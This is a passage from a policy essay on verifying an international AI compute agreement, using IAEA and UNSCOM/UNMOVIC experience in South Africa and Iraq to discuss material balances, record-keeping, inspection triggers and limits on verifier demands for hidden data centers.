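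The first results didn't balance. The waste was a likely source of error because there was so much of it. In 400 tonnes of waste, for example, an error of 0.01 percentage points in the measured concentration amounts to 40 kg of uranium-235, more than the 25 kg that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. After further work on the records and the waste, the agency concluded in 1993 that South Africa's declaration was consistent with what the plant could have produced.

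The balance was still not exact. The IAEA could accept the remaining uncertainty because South Africa had kept its production records, its staff could talk freely, and the government let inspectors go almost anywhere they asked. Inspectors could also measure the uranium from the weapons, which still existed. South Africa had not been completely open, since it kept the weapons programme secret for nearly two years after signing the treaty. But once it admitted the programme, its explanations were consistent with records made at the time.

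### Evidence that can clear a state

A state accused of hiding a data center will have trouble proving that none exists, but it can more easily show where the coal or electricity went. If its power plants seem to burn too much coal, it can invite inspectors to run one for a week and measure the coal used per kWh. Inspectors can repeat the test at other plants and in other seasons. If a smelter's electricity use looks too high, they can read its meter and weigh the metal it produces.

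To explain a discrepancy from past years, a state needs records made at the time, preferably ones that others can confirm. An agreement should therefore require states to keep hourly meter readings, coal delivery receipts and the serial numbers of AI chips for perhaps ten years. Iraq broke the rule that destruction must be witnessed, and the same rule should apply when a data center closes. If the owner scraps 100,000 chips without a witness, the verifier may spend years looking for them.

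Some records will be missing, and the verifier needs a way to close a case without them. UNMOVIC judged that further questions about yeast extract were unlikely to make the balance more precise, and suggested that stronger monitoring could compensate for some unanswerable questions. This should work better for electricity than for anthrax, because anthrax spores can sit in a tank for years while a data center needs power every day. If the verifier can install meters from now on, an old unexplained mismatch becomes less important, although the state may already have trained a model that it can keep.

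Clean inspections should count as evidence too. Suppose one alarm in six is real, as in the earlier example of 100 states, and that a visit to the suspected site would find a hidden data center 80% of the time. After one visit that finds nothing, the chance that the alarm was real falls from 1 in 6 to 1 in 26:

- Chance after a clean visit = (1/6 × 0.2) ÷ (1/6 × 0.2 + 5/6) = 1/26

Conetta argued that more than 2,000 inspections without finding a hidden store should have raised confidence in Iraq. That reasoning fails if inspectors can look at the evidence without recognising it. UNSCOM inspected the Al Hakam factory in September 1991, saw a fake laboratory and didn't establish the factory's purpose until more than three years later. A hall full of AI servers would be harder to pass off as something else.

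The verifier can also report degrees of confidence instead of only "accounted for" and "unaccounted for". UNSCOM had high confidence about items its inspectors had seen destroyed, less about those Iraq said it had destroyed without inspectors present, and little or none about those that had left no documents or remains. In 2002 and 2003 governments often dropped these distinctions and treated everything in the last group as a hidden weapon.

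### When to inspect and when to stop asking

A mismatch alone is a weak reason to demand an inspection. It becomes a strong one when an independent record contradicts the state's explanation, the state changes its explanation, or several features support the same conclusion, as the drums, quantities and types of growth media did. A missed deadline should also be enough to justify demanding an inspection.

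Without such rules, a state can keep a case open almost indefinitely by submitting new answers. Iraq submitted five declarations of its biological programme between 1992 and 1997, and called each one full, final and complete. It rehearsed answers before inspectors came, and said that documents no longer existed until inspectors found them. Each new declaration gave the inspectors more work. A state could keep training models in a hidden data center while inspectors worked through its answers.

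An agreement could limit the state to one written answer within, say, 30 days and one correction after that. If the correction also failed to explain the discrepancy, the verifier could inspect without proving that the state had broken the agreement. Iraq demanded such proof in August 1998, saying that UNSCOM must either show that Iraq still had banned items or declare it disarmed. UNSCOM refused because Iraq controlled most of the information. That was reasonable, but if the whole burden of proof falls on the accused state, an honest state with poor records can never meet it.

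The verifier's requests therefore need limits too. In 1999 the Security Council required that the remaining tasks for Iraq be "clearly defined and precise". UNMOVIC took this as protection against inspectors asking for new evidence each time Iraq supplied what they had requested. It grouped about 100 open questions into 29 subjects and listed what Iraq could do about each, though it acknowledged that a complete list was often hard to write. For an electricity discrepancy, the list might name the plants to test, the meters to read and how large a mismatch the verifier would then accept.
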